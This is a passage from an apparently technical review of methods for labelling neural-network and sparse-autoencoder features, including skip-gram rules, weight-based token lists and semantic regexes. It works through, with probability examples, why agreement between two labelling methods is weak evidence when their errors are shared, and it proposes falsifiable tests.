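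The paper concludes that around 100 skip-gram rules describe most features well. The rules worked less well in higher layers, where they also needed more terms. Ranking pairs by their effect on texts found more of the activating texts with fewer rules, but it also produced more false positives.

Like other balanced tests, this one was lenient toward broad rules, as Friedman and colleagues acknowledge, because it compared each feature's strongest activations with random inactive texts. A rule that predicted no activations also got a perfect score of 1 for avoiding false alarms. The predictions used only skip-grams, so the test didn't measure how much absence rules would improve them. These exceptions seem to be common, but the paper reports them in over a quarter of first-layer features in one place and over a third in another.

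A list of 100 skip-grams is also hard to read, and beyond the first layer its terms are features of earlier layers rather than words, so they need labels of their own. The method assumes that the features that attract attention are the same ones that raise the output feature, which isn't always true.

### Token lists from a feature's weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, use only weights. They find the tokens that should activate a feature by multiplying its encoder vector with the network's input embeddings for all tokens. For the tokens that the feature promotes, they use the same kind of list as Gur-Arieh and colleagues, but measure the list's coherence instead of having a language model describe it.

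A feature counts as "semantic" if its top ten tokens are similar in spelling and in their vectors and if its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. One such feature in Gemma 2 9B promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". Judged by their output tokens, 24% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B are semantic, averaged over all layers. These shares depend on the cut-offs, which Liu and Deng set at the median of one layer for each of the three measures. About 50% of features pass with cut-offs at the 25th percentile, and about 10% pass with cut-offs at the 75th. The pattern across layers is more robust. In Llama 3.1 8B, early layers have many features tied to particular input tokens, and late layers have many that promote particular output tokens.

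Liu and Deng then tested the lists by removing features. They set a semantic feature to zero on the text that activates it most and measured how much the score of its top token changed. For comparison, they removed a non-semantic feature of similar size that was active at the same position. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer, with median changes of 0.8 to 7.1 for semantic features and 0.02 to 0.13 for non-semantic ones.

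This prediction could have failed, since dozens of layers may lie between a feature and the output. But the comparison favours the semantic feature, because both measurements used that feature's top token. Measuring the other feature on its own top token would show whether a coherent list improves the prediction. The test also counted changes in either direction, although removing a feature should lower the score of a token it promotes. It covers only what a feature promotes, not what activates it.

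Some features mainly influence attention in the next layer, and they need not have a coherent list of tokens. Liu and Deng used the weights to identify such features. Removing them changed the attention they were expected to influence more than removing comparison features did, by a median factor of at least 9.

### Syntax, checking and origin

Calling all these labels "symbolic", as people sometimes do, doesn't show that they are reliable. A computer can't check every label that has formal syntax, though it can check some labels written by a language model.

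| Label | Formal syntax | A computer can check it | Derived without a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence from GPT-4 | no | no | no |
| Semantic regex | yes | symbols only | no |
| Ordinary regular expression written by a language model | yes | yes | no |
| Concept Induction label | yes | on annotated inputs | yes |
| Skip-gram or absence rule | yes | yes | yes |
| List of promoted tokens | only a list | yes, by removing the feature | yes |

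GPT-4o mini wrote the semantic regexes from each feature's ten strongest examples. It also decided whether a passage was about politics and whether a word belonged to the field of colours. Nothing in this process enforces the syntax. One prompt even includes the example `[:topic German Language:]`, although the rule language has no "topic" element. The formal syntax still lets a program count the elements in thousands of labels, which is how Boggust and colleagues found that labels become longer and more abstract in later layers.

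All three properties are easy to achieve with tabular data because the columns already have names. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) trained an autoencoder on a network that predicts outcomes from such data, then used a rule-learning program to describe the rows that activate each feature most strongly. On census data, one rule was "capital gain above 34,569", which covered 153 of the feature's 212 strongly activating rows. Another rule described women aged 18 or under who work at most 24 hours a week, but it covered only 236 of 978 rows. That rule is exact and anyone can check it, but it misses about three-quarters of the rows that strongly activate the feature.

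### When two labels agree

Suppose Concept Induction and GPT-4 both label a neuron "crosswalk". It is tempting to conclude that the label is right, because two such different methods would hardly make the same mistake. The argument has three premises:

- Each method is usually right.
- Their errors are independent.
- Both vocabularies can express the correct concept.

If the premises hold, agreement is strong evidence. Let a be the share of units that each method labels correctly, and suppose that the errors are spread evenly over w wrong labels. Both methods are right on a² of the units and give the same wrong label on (1 − a)²/w, so

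P(right | agree) = a² / (a² + (1 − a)²/w)

With a = 0.7 and w = 100, this is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.0009), or about 99.8%.

Now suppose that something misleads both methods into the same wrong label on 20% of units, while each is still right on 70% overall. On the other 80% of units, each must then be right 0.7/0.8 = 87.5% of the time. If their remaining errors are independent, both are right on 0.8 · 0.875² ≈ 61% of all units. An agreed label is therefore right about 61/(61 + 20) ≈ 75% of the time, hardly better than the 70% for one method alone. Smaller shares of common errors also do damage:

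| Units where both are misled in the same way | Units where the labels agree | Agreed labels that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 49% | 99.8% |
| 5% | 57% | 91% |
| 10% | 64% | 84% |
| 20% | 81% | 75% |

The methods agree most often in the row where agreement is the weakest evidence that a label is correct. A high rate of agreement therefore does not justify confidence unless one knows how many errors the methods share.

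Nobody has shown that either method is right on 70% of hidden units. Concept Induction's first-ranked labels passed a lenient test for only 20 of 50 neurons. Low accuracy matters much more when the two methods share errors. If each method were right 40% of the time, a label they agreed on would still be 98% likely to be correct with independent, evenly spread errors, but only about 50% likely when both made the same error on 20% of units.

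The assumption that errors are spread evenly over 100 wrong labels is also unrealistic. If half of each method's errors were the same stock label, such as "street", independent methods would often give it by coincidence, and a label they agreed on would be right about 96% of the time.

The two methods are often not fully independent, because they work from the same top-activating inputs. In Dalal and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4 read the object lists of the same images that Concept Induction used. If annotators had overlooked the crosswalks in those images, neither method could have found them. In Boggust and colleagues' comparison, the same model wrote both the semantic regexes and the sentences from each feature's strongest examples, so neither would be likely to mention an exception for "twitter".

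Boggust and colleagues argue that the same model can both write and judge labels because the calls are independent. But separate calls to a model share its biases, and even different models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantial agreement between models on questions both got wrong, especially between more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model. Multiple-choice questions offer few wrong answers, so the rate of matching errors may well be lower for free-text labels, but it is unlikely to be close to zero.

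Rules derived from weights are arguably a more independent check because they don't depend on which examples activated the feature most. That independence can still be lost in the comparison. Liu and Deng asked Llama 3 70B whether the top tokens of a feature had a coherent meaning, and its answers matched their classification well (a kappa of 0.83). But they gave the model five tokens from the same lists they had used for the classification, and they sampled only features that passed all three criteria or failed all three. The agreement supports the cut-offs for clear cases, but it can't reveal a mistake in the lists.

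A semantic regex can't count, and it has no "not", so it can't express "web addresses, unless the text mentions Twitter". In Dalal and colleagues' set-up, Concept Induction could name objects but not scenes. If neither of two methods can express the right concept, they can agree only on a wrong or approximate label.

### What disagreement shows

If two labels make incompatible claims, at least one of them is wrong. If two methods are each 70% accurate and their errors are independent, they disagree on about 51% of units. On those units, each method is right about 41% of the time, and both are wrong about 18% of the time. Comparing labels is therefore an easy way to find units that need a closer look, but it doesn't show which label to keep.

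The labels may also differ without conflicting, as "road" and "urban street scene" do for neuron 48.

To measure how many errors two methods share, researchers could run both on output neurons, whose correct labels are known, and count how often both give the same wrong label. The measured rate might not hold for hidden neurons, but it would replace the assumed 20%.

### A check that can fail

A better check uses different inputs and annotations from the labelling process and starts from a prediction that could be false. For the "crosswalk" neuron, researchers could take photographs from another collection and have people who don't know the label mark the crosswalks. Before recording any activations, they would state how many of the marked pictures, and how few of the others, should activate the neuron. They could also edit the crosswalks out of some pictures and predict that the activation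 will fall.

Friedman and colleagues tested absence rules in a similar way. They used the weights to find words that should suppress a feature, then added one to four copies to the beginning of texts that contained the right skip-gram. On average, the activation fell further with each copy. The test required no annotators or language models, and its result could have contradicted the rule. They don't report a comparison with neutral words, which would make the evidence stronger because any added word takes some attention.

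Automated pipelines have begun to include such tests. *SAGE* (2025) instructs its explainer to state only hypotheses that can be tested by running the model, including at least one about text that should not activate the feature. The pipeline in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) generates matching, non-matching, borderline and deliberately misleading texts and compares the predictions with real activations. By default, it tests and revises the label for up to three rounds, stopping early once accuracy reaches 80% and confidence reaches 85%. If a wrong label had a 10% chance of passing each round, it would have a 27% chance of passing at least one of three. The final label therefore needs one more test on new texts, with no revision afterward.

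Such a test can be much stronger evidence for a label than agreement between two methods. Suppose both methods agree on a label, but it has only a 75% chance of being right because they share errors. If right labels pass a separate test 90% of the time and wrong ones 20% of the time, a pass raises the probability to 0.75 · 0.9 / (0.75 · 0.9 + 0.25 · 0.2) ≈ 93%. If the test used the same images and annotations as the labelling, wrong labels might pass 80% of the time, and a pass would raise the probability only to 77%.
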